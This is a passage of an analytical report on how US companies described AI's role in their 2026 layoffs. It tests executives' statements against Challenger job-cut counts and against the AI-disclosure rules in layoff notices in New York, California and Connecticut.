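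Of the five companies that mentioned AI, only Block told remaining staff that AI tools could already do the work of those who had gone. The others said that AI needed money, would help profits or would eventually change jobs. Executives may be willing to mention AI but reluctant to say that it can already do the jobs they cut. Block's Jack Dorsey seemed to think that others were holding back, since he wrote that he would rather get there "honestly and on our own terms". But he was also praising himself, and he offered no evidence about anyone else.

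However, the same pattern would appear if executives were being accurate. If AI had replaced few people by early 2026, few truthful executives would claim that it had, and they would talk about budgets and the future instead. Distinguishing reluctance from accuracy would require knowing what the AI tools were doing inside each company, which none of the announcements explained.

Executives also have a legal reason to be careful. Kelsey Szamet, an employment lawyer in Los Angeles, told LeadDev that a company that publicly blames AI while discussing cost savings internally could face trouble if the dismissed workers sue. She advised companies to cite AI only when they can point to concrete changes it has made to their organisation. A company that followed this advice would stay silent about AI when its role in the cuts was real but hard to document, because of the legal risk rather than concern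 about staff morale.

### Replies to Amodei at Davos

Kahn (2026) found in *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn't coming for jobs as fast* that few of the executives there shared Amodei's view of office jobs. Ravi Kumar, who runs the technology services company Cognizant, told Kahn that it was hiring more graduates than ever because they learn quickly and AI makes them as productive as experienced staff. Raj Sharma of the accounting firm EY said that AI agents had made tax work for medium-sized companies profitable, so EY could now pursue a $6 billion market "without firing a single employee".

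Reuters reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke of "jobs, jobs, jobs" in energy, chip-making and construction. After more than a dozen meetings with senior executives, Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted to move from using AI to save money to using it to grow.

All of these people had a commercial interest in AI, since Nvidia makes the chips and Cognizant and EY advise companies on using it. But they also had grounds for disagreeing with Amodei. Kahn points out that Amodei had predicted AI would write up to 90% of code by the end of 2025. This came true at Anthropic, but at other software companies the share was 25% to 40%. An executive at a company where AI was spreading that slowly could sincerely doubt Amodei's forecast.

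Executives at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, have described AI's effect on its support staff in both alarming and reassuring terms. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI had helped reduce the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". At Davos another executive, Srinivas Tallapragada, told Kahn that the company had retrained some of its support agents to help customers install AI agents. Half of its hires the previous year had come from inside the company, compared with 19% in the past. The two accounts are compatible, because a department can lose thousands of jobs while some of its workers move elsewhere in the company.

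Two executives at Davos made the opposite accusation to Munster's. They told Reuters that companies would use AI as an excuse for layoffs they were planning anyway (*Jobs, jobs, jobs the AI mantra in Davos*, 2026). The article came out on the same day as Munster's post.

In February, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told CNBC-TV18 at a summit in India that there was "some AI washing" and also "some real displacement by AI" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). He expected the displacement to become noticeable over the next few years.

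The first half of that sentence is thin evidence, though many people have quoted it as a confession from the industry. Altman said he didn't know the percentage, and he named no company. He can't have meant Block, because Rogelberg's article first appeared a week before Dorsey's announcement. He also had a stake in the matter, because employers who wrongly blame layoffs on AI damage the reputation of OpenAI's products. Still, his remark and the two at Davos show that people close to these decisions thought AI was convenient to blame, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that naming it is always painful.

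### More hopeful statements in May and June

In May Amodei began to sound more hopeful. He said companies could use AI to get more done instead of laying people off, though he did not rule out "enduring job loss", according to Tech Brew. Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how fast AI would wipe out office jobs. In June Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told an audience in Paris that AI would lead to "a labour shortage", The Next Web reported in *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job*.

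The Next Web attributed the change to self-interest. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and small investors are unlikely to buy shares in companies that predict mass job losses. Bezos was by then running his own AI company, Prometheus. An economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Tech Brew, that it is "simply bad business" to say that your product will destroy the economy. But Amodei said this in 2025, when it was also bad for business, so the commercial motive explains the change only if the coming share sales or public anger had made it stronger.

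The executives may also have come to expect fewer job cuts from AI. In surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI to reduce their headcount fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 24% that December. Ordinary employers had therefore lowered their expectations months before the AI companies softened their tone. Some had found the technology harder to use than they had hoped, and Tech Brew reported that Ford was rehiring engineers to fix quality problems that automation had not solved.

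Not all employers cutting jobs that spring adopted the new tone. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, cited AI in April when it announced about 1,000 layoffs, 16% of its staff. In May the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut about 700 jobs and said it would rebuild around small "AI-native" teams. Meta cut roughly 8,000 jobs the same month. According to The Next Web, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that capital spending had driven the cuts, rather than productivity gains from AI.

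### "Not being replaced by AI"

By the summer, some companies had begun denying that AI was replacing the people who were leaving, then saying that it was changing everyone's work. Microsoft did both when it cut about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its staff. *Microsoft Restructures Workforce* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026) dates the cuts to 6 July. Amy Coleman, the company's chief people officer, told employees in *The latest in our company transformation* that "the roles eliminated today are not being replaced by AI". In the next sentences she wrote that AI was changing how work gets done and that software could now do some everyday tasks.

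Coleman denied that software was taking over those particular jobs, but her denial does not rule out cuts made in anticipation of AI or to free money for it. She wrote that the company was moving engineers to work alongside customers and speed up their use of new technology, so demand for AI may have shaped the reorganisation in the commercial division. The link to AI is much harder to see in the Xbox games division, which also lost jobs.

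Patreon, through which fans pay artists and writers, laid off 93 people, a fifth of its staff, on 23 July. 404 Media's *Patreon Lays Off 20 Percent of Its Workforce* broke the news, based on an email that chief executive Jack Conte had sent to staff and creators. Conte called the business "healthy and strong". He said he was "flattening the organization" so that it could adapt faster, according to Net Influencer's *Patreon Cuts 20% of Staff in Second Major Layoff Since 2022*.

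Unchained Music's *Patreon Cut a Fifth of Its Staff* (2026) quotes Conte as writing that AI had "fundamentally transformed the tech industry" but that the tools "are not substitutes" for creativity and judgement. The Next Web's *Patreon cut 20% of its staff* (2026) called this a "careful non-answer" that many technology companies were giving that year. The criticism is fair to the extent that Conte never explained how such a deep change could have had no effect on the number of people Patreon needed. He also had to consider his customers, since many artists resent AI and Patreon depends on their income.

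Etsy, the marketplace for handmade goods, followed on 5 August with about 220 job cuts, 12% of its staff. Its chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, told employees that the cuts "weren't driven by AI" and that saving money was a result, not the aim, according to Inside Retail's *Etsy culls workforce*. Retail Dive reported that she wanted to combine talented people with new technology and "not replace one with the other". She said the cuts were meant to make teams flatter and faster.

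Most of the cuts fell on product and engineering staff, as Channel Insider's *Etsy to Cut 220 Jobs* (2026) noted. AI could explain cuts there, given how much code the models can write, but so could a decision to merge teams. Etsy counted the savings in a better profit forecast and announced a further $2 billion of share buybacks at the same time, according to Morton's *Etsy Lays Off 220 Employees, Cutting 12% Of Workforce In Restructuring*. This makes Patel Goyal's claim about cost harder to believe than her claim about AI, which may well have been right.

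### How companies chose the wording

An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company had looked for wording that acknowledged "two truths": it was not replacing people, but it did need new skills as AI became a normal part of work. The spokesperson added that leaders now had to be very specific about their reasons to avoid looking like "just one of the many" (*CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs*).

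This is unusually direct evidence of what a company was thinking when it wrote about AI and layoffs. It partly supports Munster, because Etsy treated the subject as delicate and worked hard on the phrasing. But the spokesperson was worried about Etsy's reputation and did not mention the morale of the remaining staff. The careful drafting also doesn't show that the statement was false, since a company that has not replaced anyone with AI has good reason to say so clearly when the public suspects otherwise.

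Axios contrasts this caution with earlier boasts. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Such claims please investors who want proof that AI spending pays off, but alarm employees who hear that their bosses would like to replace them. The advisers Axios interviewed therefore told companies to explain, long before any layoffs, how AI is changing jobs, and not to present the layoffs as a triumph of AI. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas warned that a reputation for replacing people with software can "taint a company".

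They also told companies to give every audience the same explanation, because staff listen to earnings calls and internal messages leak. If companies take that advice, comparing what executives tell staff with what they tell investors becomes a less useful test of Munster's claim about morale, because executives who want to protect morale will give investors the soothing version too.

*A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026), from the research firm Gartner, warns chief communications officers against exaggerating AI's role in layoffs and tells them to challenge colleagues who try to. Gartner had found that less than 1% of layoffs in 2025 resulted directly from productivity gains through AI. The guide also asks companies to be accurate about any part AI did play, but it warns only against overstatement.

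Both sets of advice push companies towards saying less about AI. By this advice, a company that has replaced people with AI can expect to hurt its reputation by admitting it, and one that hasn't can expect to lose trust by claiming it has. The summer denials are therefore weaker evidence than they would have been two years earlier, when a company that replaced people with software was more likely to boast about it. The advice can't have prompted all of them, though, because Gartner published its guide on 22 July, two weeks after Microsoft's memo.

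### Which companies make the news

Reporters picked these cases because they were interesting. Block's 4,000 job cuts became famous because Dorsey made a striking claim about AI in his letter. Patreon and Etsy cut only 313 jobs between them, but both companies are well known and their denials made good headlines. Technology companies are heavily over-represented, and they are also the most likely to use AI, sell it or feel threatened by it.

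The seven companies in the table cut about 14,000 jobs worldwide. US employers alone announced 1.2 million job cuts in 2025, according to Zillman, or about 300,000 in an average quarter. Seven announcements cannot show how often employers in general blame AI, and adding more famous companies would not help much.

Public statements are also poor evidence of whether executives are hiding AI's role in layoffs. An executive who hides it will talk about management layers or priorities, as will one whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI. The best-known statements also may not be representative. In July, when Microsoft and Patreon issued their denials, US employers cited AI more often than any other reason for announced job cuts, as they had in each of the previous four months, according to Challenger figures reported by Axios.

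## How many announced job cuts were blamed on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, produces the monthly figures that show AI as the top reason for job cuts. It adds up the cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by reason. This **Challenger count** covers 30 industries and has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

### How Challenger makes the count

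Challenger counts announced job cuts rather than actual departures. The financial exchange operator CME Group says in its guide to economic reports that the count is based on mass-layoff data that state labour departments collect. CME Group advises caution because the count does not separate cuts planned for the next few weeks from those planned for the distant future. Challenger also uses companies' own publications, such as the annual filing in which the computer maker Dell disclosed a smaller workforce. The count includes some people who take early retirement or another offer to leave.

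When a company plans job cuts over several years, Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the announced figure, according to its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026). In June 2025, for example, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) said it would cut 7,000 office jobs over two years, and Challenger's total for consumer products rose from 3,233 in May to 9,500 in June.

The count can also include jobs abroad, because Challenger lists a cut by the place of the layoff or by the company's headquarters, whichever the announcement gives. In January 2026, Challenger used Amazon's company-wide figure of 16,000, although Amazon has office staff in many countries.

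Challenger also decides which reason to record. It assigns each cut only one reason, so the counts for each reason add up to the total. A layoff with several causes therefore counts either entirely as AI or not at all, which is crude for a company like Atlassian that gave several reasons for its cuts.

Two cases from July 2026 show how Challenger decides which job cuts to attribute to AI. The payments company Visa announced a 7% staff reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger listed it under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing jobs after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing the nurses, which the hospital called misleading. Challenger listed those cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category it uses when an employer gives new technology as the main reason and alludes to AI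 without tying it directly to the cuts. A separate category covers technological updates that involve other automation.

The middle category, for cuts blamed on new technology, held 20,219 cuts in 2025, the same total Fortune (2025) had reported by early August. In 2026 it was empty until Montefiore's cuts. Adding the 20,219 to the 54,836 cuts blamed on AI would raise the 2025 AI figure by 37%. Some of the increase in 2026 may therefore have come from employers citing "AI" where they had earlier cited new technology.

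Amazon's 16,000 January cuts show how much one such decision can change AI's share of the total. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the cuts appeared to be due more to "over hiring and reducing layers" than to AI. If the firm had agreed with Munster and attributed all 16,000 to AI, the AI share of that month's cuts would have been 22% instead of 7%.

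### The figures from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024 together, Challenger recorded 16,989 job cuts that employers attributed to AI, about 1% of all cuts. In 2025 it recorded 54,836, or 4.5% of that year's cuts, and most were concentrated in two months. Fortune (2025) reported 31,039 in October, more than half of the year's AI-attributed total. About 10,000 more were announced in July, but only 142 in December.

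The 2026 figures vary just as much from month to month:

| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
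| September | 43,281 | about 3,900 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI ranked fifth among the reasons for job cuts announced in January, the month of Munster's post. The top reason was the loss of a contract, and almost all of those cuts came from the delivery company UPS, which said it would cut 30,000 jobs after ending its work for Amazon. Challenger noted that Dow had cited AI and automation for its 4,500 cuts. If Challenger counted all of them under AI, they made up 59% of January's AI total, though AI was only part of Dow's explanation.

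AI was still the fifth most cited reason for job cuts in February, behind closures, economic conditions, restructuring and cost-cutting, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026). DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, compared the month's 4,680 AI-attributed cuts with the nearly 4,000 at Block. Dorsey had plainly attributed Block's cuts to AI, so Challenger almost certainly included them in its AI total, which would leave fewer than 1,000 for all other US employers.

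AI became the leading reason given for job cuts in March and remained so through July. Most of the technology industry's 18,720 cuts in March came from Dell's filing, so a single document may again account for much of the jump. In the first quarter, AI accounted for 27,645 of 217,362 cuts, or 13%. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026), Andy Challenger said that AI was replacing some roles in technology companies, where it can write code, but that companies were also moving money into AI "at the expense of jobs". According to CME Group (2026), he told reporters that the money for the 21,490 roles cut in April was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the roles themselves. The AI category therefore includes both jobs replaced by software and jobs cut to pay for data centres.

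Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May. Technology companies announced their most cuts in a month since August 2024, and financial technology firms also attributed most of their 5,731 cuts to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). The number of cuts blamed on AI then fell quickly. Taborda (2026) reported in *US Job Cuts Rise in August* that by August AI was only the fourth most cited reason, well behind restructuring.

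Subtracting the running totals gives 5,226 AI-attributed cuts for September and October together. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, put November's figure at more than 16 times October's, which makes October's about 1,300. The monthly count swings between figures as far apart as 38,579 in May and about 1,300 in October because of the timing of a few large announcements, so a single month is a poor guide to what the technology can do.

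### A larger share of fewer cuts

Adding up 11 months removes some of this noise, though comparing one year with another brings its own difficulty:

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| AI-attributed cuts | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| Cuts for all other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| AI share | 4.7% | 20.6% | |

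AI's share of announced cuts more than quadrupled, from 4.7% in 2025 to 20.6% in 2026, but the number of AI-attributed cuts grew by a factor of only 2.6. The share grew faster because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. If the total in 2026 had been the same as in 2025, the AI share would have been 12.2% (142,393 of 1,170,821). By this measure, the growth in AI-attributed cuts explains a little under half of the rise in AI's share, and the smaller total explains the rest.

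The 2025 total was unusually high because of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's campaign to shrink the federal government. Challenger attributed 293,753 cuts directly to DOGE. Without them, AI's share in 2025 would have been 6.2%, and cuts for other reasons would have fallen by a third in 2026 instead of half.

Comparing 2026 with 2024 avoids the federal layoffs. Employers announced about 722,600 cuts in the first 11 months of 2024, based on the annual total and the December figure in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). The 2026 total was 4% lower. Employers therefore announced no more cuts overall, although the share they blamed on AI had risen from almost none to a fifth.

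A rising AI figure and a flat total are consistent with AI washing, in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would once have blamed on restructuring or a weak economy. But the same pattern would appear if AI had caused new layoffs while better business conditions prevented others, so the Challenger count cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Procter & Gamble and the November rebound

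Job cuts attributed to AI jumped to 20,992 in November, the most since May. Andy Challenger said that AI "was back in a big way" and that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing it as well as technology firms, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). In July, by contrast, he had described AI-related cuts as limited outside technology, and his firm had found just one case in health care, a loss of 39 jobs at a Californian telehealth company.

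However, very few employers may account for the change. P&G said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce, the people who make and ship its goods, by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, doesn't say how many jobs that is, but the industry and state totals strongly suggest roughly 14,000. Consumer-products companies announced about 14,500 more cuts than in November 2025, and employers in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, announced about 14,400 more.

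The simplest explanation is that Challenger counted about 14,000 job cuts from P&G's plan. If it attributed them all to AI, P&G accounted for two-thirds of November's AI figure. Without P&G, the AI figure would have been about 7,000, or 11% of the month's remaining cuts. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. Allstate may account for much of the increase, since it was planning to reduce its staff through an AI efficiency programme.

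P&G's cuts are also largely anticipatory, in the sense used here. They reflect what its managers expect machines to do, and are little evidence of what AI was already doing in its factories and warehouses when the company announced the plan. Many of the jobs that Challenger counted in November 2026 may still exist in 2029, and P&G can change its mind if the automation works less well than expected.

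Only three months earlier, P&G and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder had driven the 10,057 consumer-products cuts in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). Challenger attributed only 3,462 cuts across all industries to AI that month, so it must have listed most of the consumer-products cuts under other reasons.

### What the count implies about executives' silence

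Challenger counts the job cuts that employers attribute to AI, based on its interpretation of their announcements. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also notes that the count does not independently measure what drove each cut.

Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are the relevant evidence for the claim that executives avoid naming AI. In 11 months, employers publicly blamed AI for more than 142,000 job cuts, and for five months in a row they cited it more often than any other reason. Those figures rule out a general taboo on the subject. Munster's claim fitted the evidence better when he made it, since employers had cited AI for less than 5% of cuts in 2025 and 7% in January, but the share had risen to 40% by May.

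Some executives may still have kept quiet about AI, and their cuts would be missing from the count. But for AI to be behind more than half of the cuts announced through July, as Munster's first claim would require, it would have had to cause every cut that employers blamed on it and about 126,000 more. Those 126,000 would be 69% of all the cuts attributed to economic conditions, restructuring and cost-cutting, the large categories where AI could most easily be hidden. So much concealment seems unlikely when so many other companies were naming AI openly. *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026) reports that AI was the largest single reason given from January through September, so the claim would hold for that period if "primary driver" means only that and employers were telling the truth.

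Andy Challenger said in July that naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away", and that companies had therefore swung from hedging to "aggressively citing it". The worry about employees is the motive Munster described. But by Challenger's account, many companies had decided that pleasing investors mattered more, which gives them a reason to exaggerate AI's role. He also expected companies to become more careful as regulation took shape, which would make the count harder to interpret. An employer risks little by giving a wrong explanation in a press release, but New York State asks about automation in its layoff notices, which are official filings.

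## What employers told state governments

Large US employers must notify the government and their staff before a mass layoff. This is called a **WARN notice**, after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), federal law requires a company with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' notice if it closes a site where 50 or more people work or lays off 500 or more people at one site. A layoff of 50 to 499 people counts only if it includes at least a third of the site's full-time staff. The company doesn't have to give a reason, as Bloomberg Government noted in *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025).

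New York's law is stricter. Businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state must give 90 days' notice of layoffs, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). A layoff of 25 people requires notice if they make up a third of the site's workers, and a layoff of 250 requires it whatever the size of the site.

New York now asks every employer that files a layoff notice the same question about AI, whereas companies can choose whether to mention AI in their press statements. This makes the notices a useful test of whether executives avoid the subject.

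### New York's checkbox

Governor Kathy Hochul announced in January 2025 that New York would ask employers whether AI had contributed to layoffs. Her labour commissioner, Roberta Reardon, wanted data that came "from the employer, not just somebody making it up", though she admitted to Bloomberg Government that defining an AI-related layoff would be hard. The state added the question to its layoff notice form that March. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, then select the technology, such as AI or robots, from a menu, according to Entrepreneur.

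By February 2026, none of the 162 employers that had filed layoff notices with New York State had ticked the box for automation. They had filed more than 750 notices, affecting nearly 28,300 employees, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, HR Grapevine reported in *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

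The total was still zero in mid-May, when lawyers from Hunton Andrews Kurth reviewed the first year in the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) repeated the finding on 3 December, but only for the year after the change, so the months since May are less certain. The state posts a reason for each notice, though it can be uninformative. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026) reports that the reason posted on 30 November 2026 for a closure affecting 731 workers at the law firm was "Other".

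Whether the zero is surprising depends on how many employers were willing to blame AI. In the Challenger count, employers blamed AI for 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025, and the same share of 28,300 jobs would be about 1,270. But a few very large announcements made up most of Challenger's AI figure, so the share of employers who blamed AI must have been smaller. If one employer in 20 had been willing to tick the box, and each decided independently, the chance of 162 blanks would be about 1 in 4,000. If only one in 100 had been willing, the chance would be about 20%, and the zero would not be surprising.

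None of the 162 employers reported that automation had contributed to its layoffs, even though the box covers robots, self-service tills and ordinary software as well as AI. That breadth makes the zero harder to believe. It seems likely that at least a few employers left the box blank when they should have ticked it, but that doesn't show how many of them were using AI.

### Why nobody ticked the box

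AI may have caused few of these layoffs. The employers gave reasons such as bankruptcy, lost contracts, relocation and the sale of the business. In New York, a company that closes an office of 500 people has to file a notice, but one that uses software to cut 50 of those jobs does not, because 50 is below both of the state's thresholds, a third of the site's staff and 250 people. The notices therefore over-represent events such as closures, which AI is unlikely to cause, and miss the gradual cuts to office staff that Munster had in mind.

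The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found something similar without using the notices. Its blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported that in an August survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, businesses were using AI a good deal more than a year earlier, but very few had laid off workers because of it. Retraining was more common than job loss, although some firms had scaled back hiring. Firms have less reason to hide AI's role in a survey than in a public notice, so the result supports the innocent explanation that AI had caused few layoffs, though a few firms did report them.

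The question is also unclear. New York changed its form without amending the law behind it, and the Hunton lawyers argued that employers might not know what counts as automation, whether AI has to be the only cause, or even whether they must answer. Gutstein and Uddin, also employment lawyers, call the checkbox mandatory, but they noted in August 2025 that the state had not yet given definitive guidance on what "artificial intelligence" means on the form. An employer could leave the box blank in good faith if it cut jobs to pay for data centres, or if it expected AI to take over the work a year later but had not yet replaced anyone with technology.

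Employers may also fear the publicity. In New York the notice goes to the affected workers, their union, the mayor and the local school district, and the first company to tick the box would make national headlines. Bloomberg Government predicted this reluctance two months before the question appeared. But Block's Jack Dorsey publicly attributed job cuts to AI, as did other employers in their announcements. Fear of publicity would explain New York's count of zero only if employers feared an official form more than a press release, perhaps because dismissed workers could use the form in court.

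Lawyers disagree about how closely the state checks the answers. Before the rule took effect, Michael Jakowsky of the law firm Jackson Lewis told Bloomberg Government that New York's labour department often contacts employers about their notices and sometimes audits them. His colleague Felice Ekelman said officials could interview the people losing their jobs, which might deter employers from giving a more innocent reason. But Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Gutstein and Uddin describe a penalty of $500 a day for failing to file a notice but mention none for a wrong answer about technology.

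The thresholds and the vague wording could together explain most of the blanks, even if few employers were dishonest. New York could check by auditing a few dozen notices from companies that use AI heavily and asking the departing staff who or what now does their work. If software has taken over the tasks, the employers gave wrong answers. The state could also define its terms and make clear that a partial cause counts. If many more employers then ticked the box, that would suggest the old wording had been the problem. If the same employers admitted AI's role in an anonymous survey but still left the box blank, fear would be the better explanation.

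### What the same companies said elsewhere

Amazon's public statements are barely compatible with its New York filings, because the company had not ruled out AI as the reason for a minority of its cuts. If any of those cuts were at a New York site named in a notice, Amazon should have ticked the box. It could reply that none were, or that AI had only made the business more competitive, as Beth Galetti argued in October, without automating anyone's job.

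The contrast looks sharper at Morgan Stanley, because Entrepreneur reported in a headline that the bank planned to lay off 2,000 workers and replace some with AI. But the headline is a journalist's summary, not a statement from the bank, and it may refer to different layoffs from those in the New York notice.

Oracle told investors in its annual report that using AI across its operations had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce," as quoted in Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. Tech.co put the reduction at about 21,000 employees in a year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a figure of 30,000 for late March alone and attributed those layoffs to a different cause, the cost of building AI infrastructure.

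Oracle's statement is evidence that executives will sometimes name AI in an official document, since annual reports carry legal risk too. But Oracle gave no number, so AI could account for a few hundred of the jobs or for most of them. Oracle was also addressing investors, who may welcome such news, whereas a WARN notice goes to departing workers and local politicians.

### California's SB 951

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a more detailed rule, SB 951, on 30 September 2026. It adds to the state's existing layoff law, Cal-WARN. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced SB 951 along with a law that bars employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone.

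The rule applies only to employers that already owe a Cal-WARN notice, which is required when a site with 75 or more workers lays off at least 50 people within 30 days, closes, or moves 100 miles or more. AI or other automated technology must also have caused the cuts "in whole or in substantial part" by "replacing or automating employment positions", according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

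The employer must then print "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. It must also list the number of jobs being cut because of the technology, their occupations and locations, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of AI system. California's Employment Development Department will publish summaries of these notices and a statewide total every quarter.

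The text contains no start date. GovBuddy notes that most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, which would mean 1 January 2027 here. Giella gives July 2027, but January seems more likely because the text contains no exception to the usual rule.

SB 951 did not change the penalties, according to the law firm Littler in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. An employer that fails to give notice owes each worker back pay and medical costs for up to 60 days, and the state can fine it up to $500 a day. Sixty days of fines would come to at most $30,000, which is little for a company cutting hundreds of jobs, so the back pay is the larger threat. But both penalties are for failing to give notice, so an employer that files on time and leaves out the details about AI may owe nothing extra, unless a court treats an incomplete notice as no notice. The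 state's labour commissioner can still examine a company's books during an investigation.

According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have required employers to report when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation, and to give displaced workers the first chance at other jobs in the company. The final law, much weaker than its sponsors wanted, requires only a state report on AI and hiring by the start of 2028. Companies that shrink by leaving posts vacant still don't have to disclose it.

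As late as June, the draft bill applied only to layoffs that AI had caused "in whole". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, replied that this was "nearly impossible to establish" because companies cut jobs for several reasons at once. It wrote that in New York, none of more than 160 notices had attributed job losses solely to AI. But 160 was roughly the number of employers, who had filed more than 750 notices, and New York had asked whether technology contributed, which is a much easier condition to meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless accepted the group's main point and added the words "or in substantial part".

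The revised test still sets a lower bar than Munster's "primary driver", so even a long list of Californian notices would not prove him right. It also leaves out some cuts that would not have happened without AI, such as those made to offset capital spending, like Meta's in May, because they do not automate anyone's position. Cuts made in anticipation of AI probably count, because the employer has to list tasks that the technology *will* take over.

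### Connecticut, and three answers about one layoff

Connecticut is the third state with such a rule. Since 1 October 2026, employers that send a federal WARN notice there have had to disclose whether the layoffs "are related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence" (as quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings) or to another technological change. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review read this to mean that AI need only have been a contributing factor.

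| | New York | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | March 2025 | 1 October 2026 | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| **Smallest layoff that counts, apart from closures** | 25 people, if they are a third of the site | 50 people, if they are a third of the site | 50 people |
| **Link to technology** | It contributed | The layoffs are related to it | It caused them wholly or in substantial part |
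| **What an employer does if there is no link** | Leaves the box blank | Says so | Files an ordinary notice |

The last row may matter most, because an employer in Connecticut that wants to hide AI's role has to give the state a wrong answer, while one in California can decide privately that AI's part was not substantial and file the same notice as other employers. A year with no technology notices in California would therefore be even harder to interpret than New York's zero. But Connecticut is small and relies on the higher federal thresholds, so it may take a long time to collect as many notices as New York did in 11 months.

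Some large employers will eventually lay people off in all three states at once and report the same decision under three different rules. If a company reports a link to AI in Connecticut but leaves the box blank in New York, the problem is probably New York's form. If it denies any link in all three states while its chief executive tells investors that AI made the cuts possible, it has given a false account to either the investors or the states.

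### Annual reports and a federal bill

New York's legislature has also tried to make up for the weaknesses of layoff notices. In early June 2026 it passed the AI Labor Information Act, 38–22 in the Senate and 105–35 in the Assembly, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The act would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report to the state every year on how AI had affected their workforce. The report would cover people displaced, hours cut, jobs created and vacancies left unfilled because of AI, as the sponsors explained in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

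Hochul had not signed the Act by 27 August, when its sponsors held an event to urge her to. Giella's December list of state rules includes New York's checkbox but not the Act, which suggests that it was still not law.

Annual reports would cover the small layoffs and hiring freezes that WARN notices miss. The state would publish the results by industry, region and size of business, so a company could admit to displacing workers without making headlines as the first to do so. The reports would therefore be a fair test of whether companies leave the checkbox empty because they fear publicity.

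They would not settle what counts as displacement. George Borrello, a Republican senator who voted against the bill, objected to its fine of $500 a day and asked how anyone would know that AI was responsible. He wondered whether it would count if he wrote an advertisement with ChatGPT instead of hiring someone. It's a good question, because the person he didn't hire would not appear in his payroll records. Borrello suggested that the labour department could survey employers instead.

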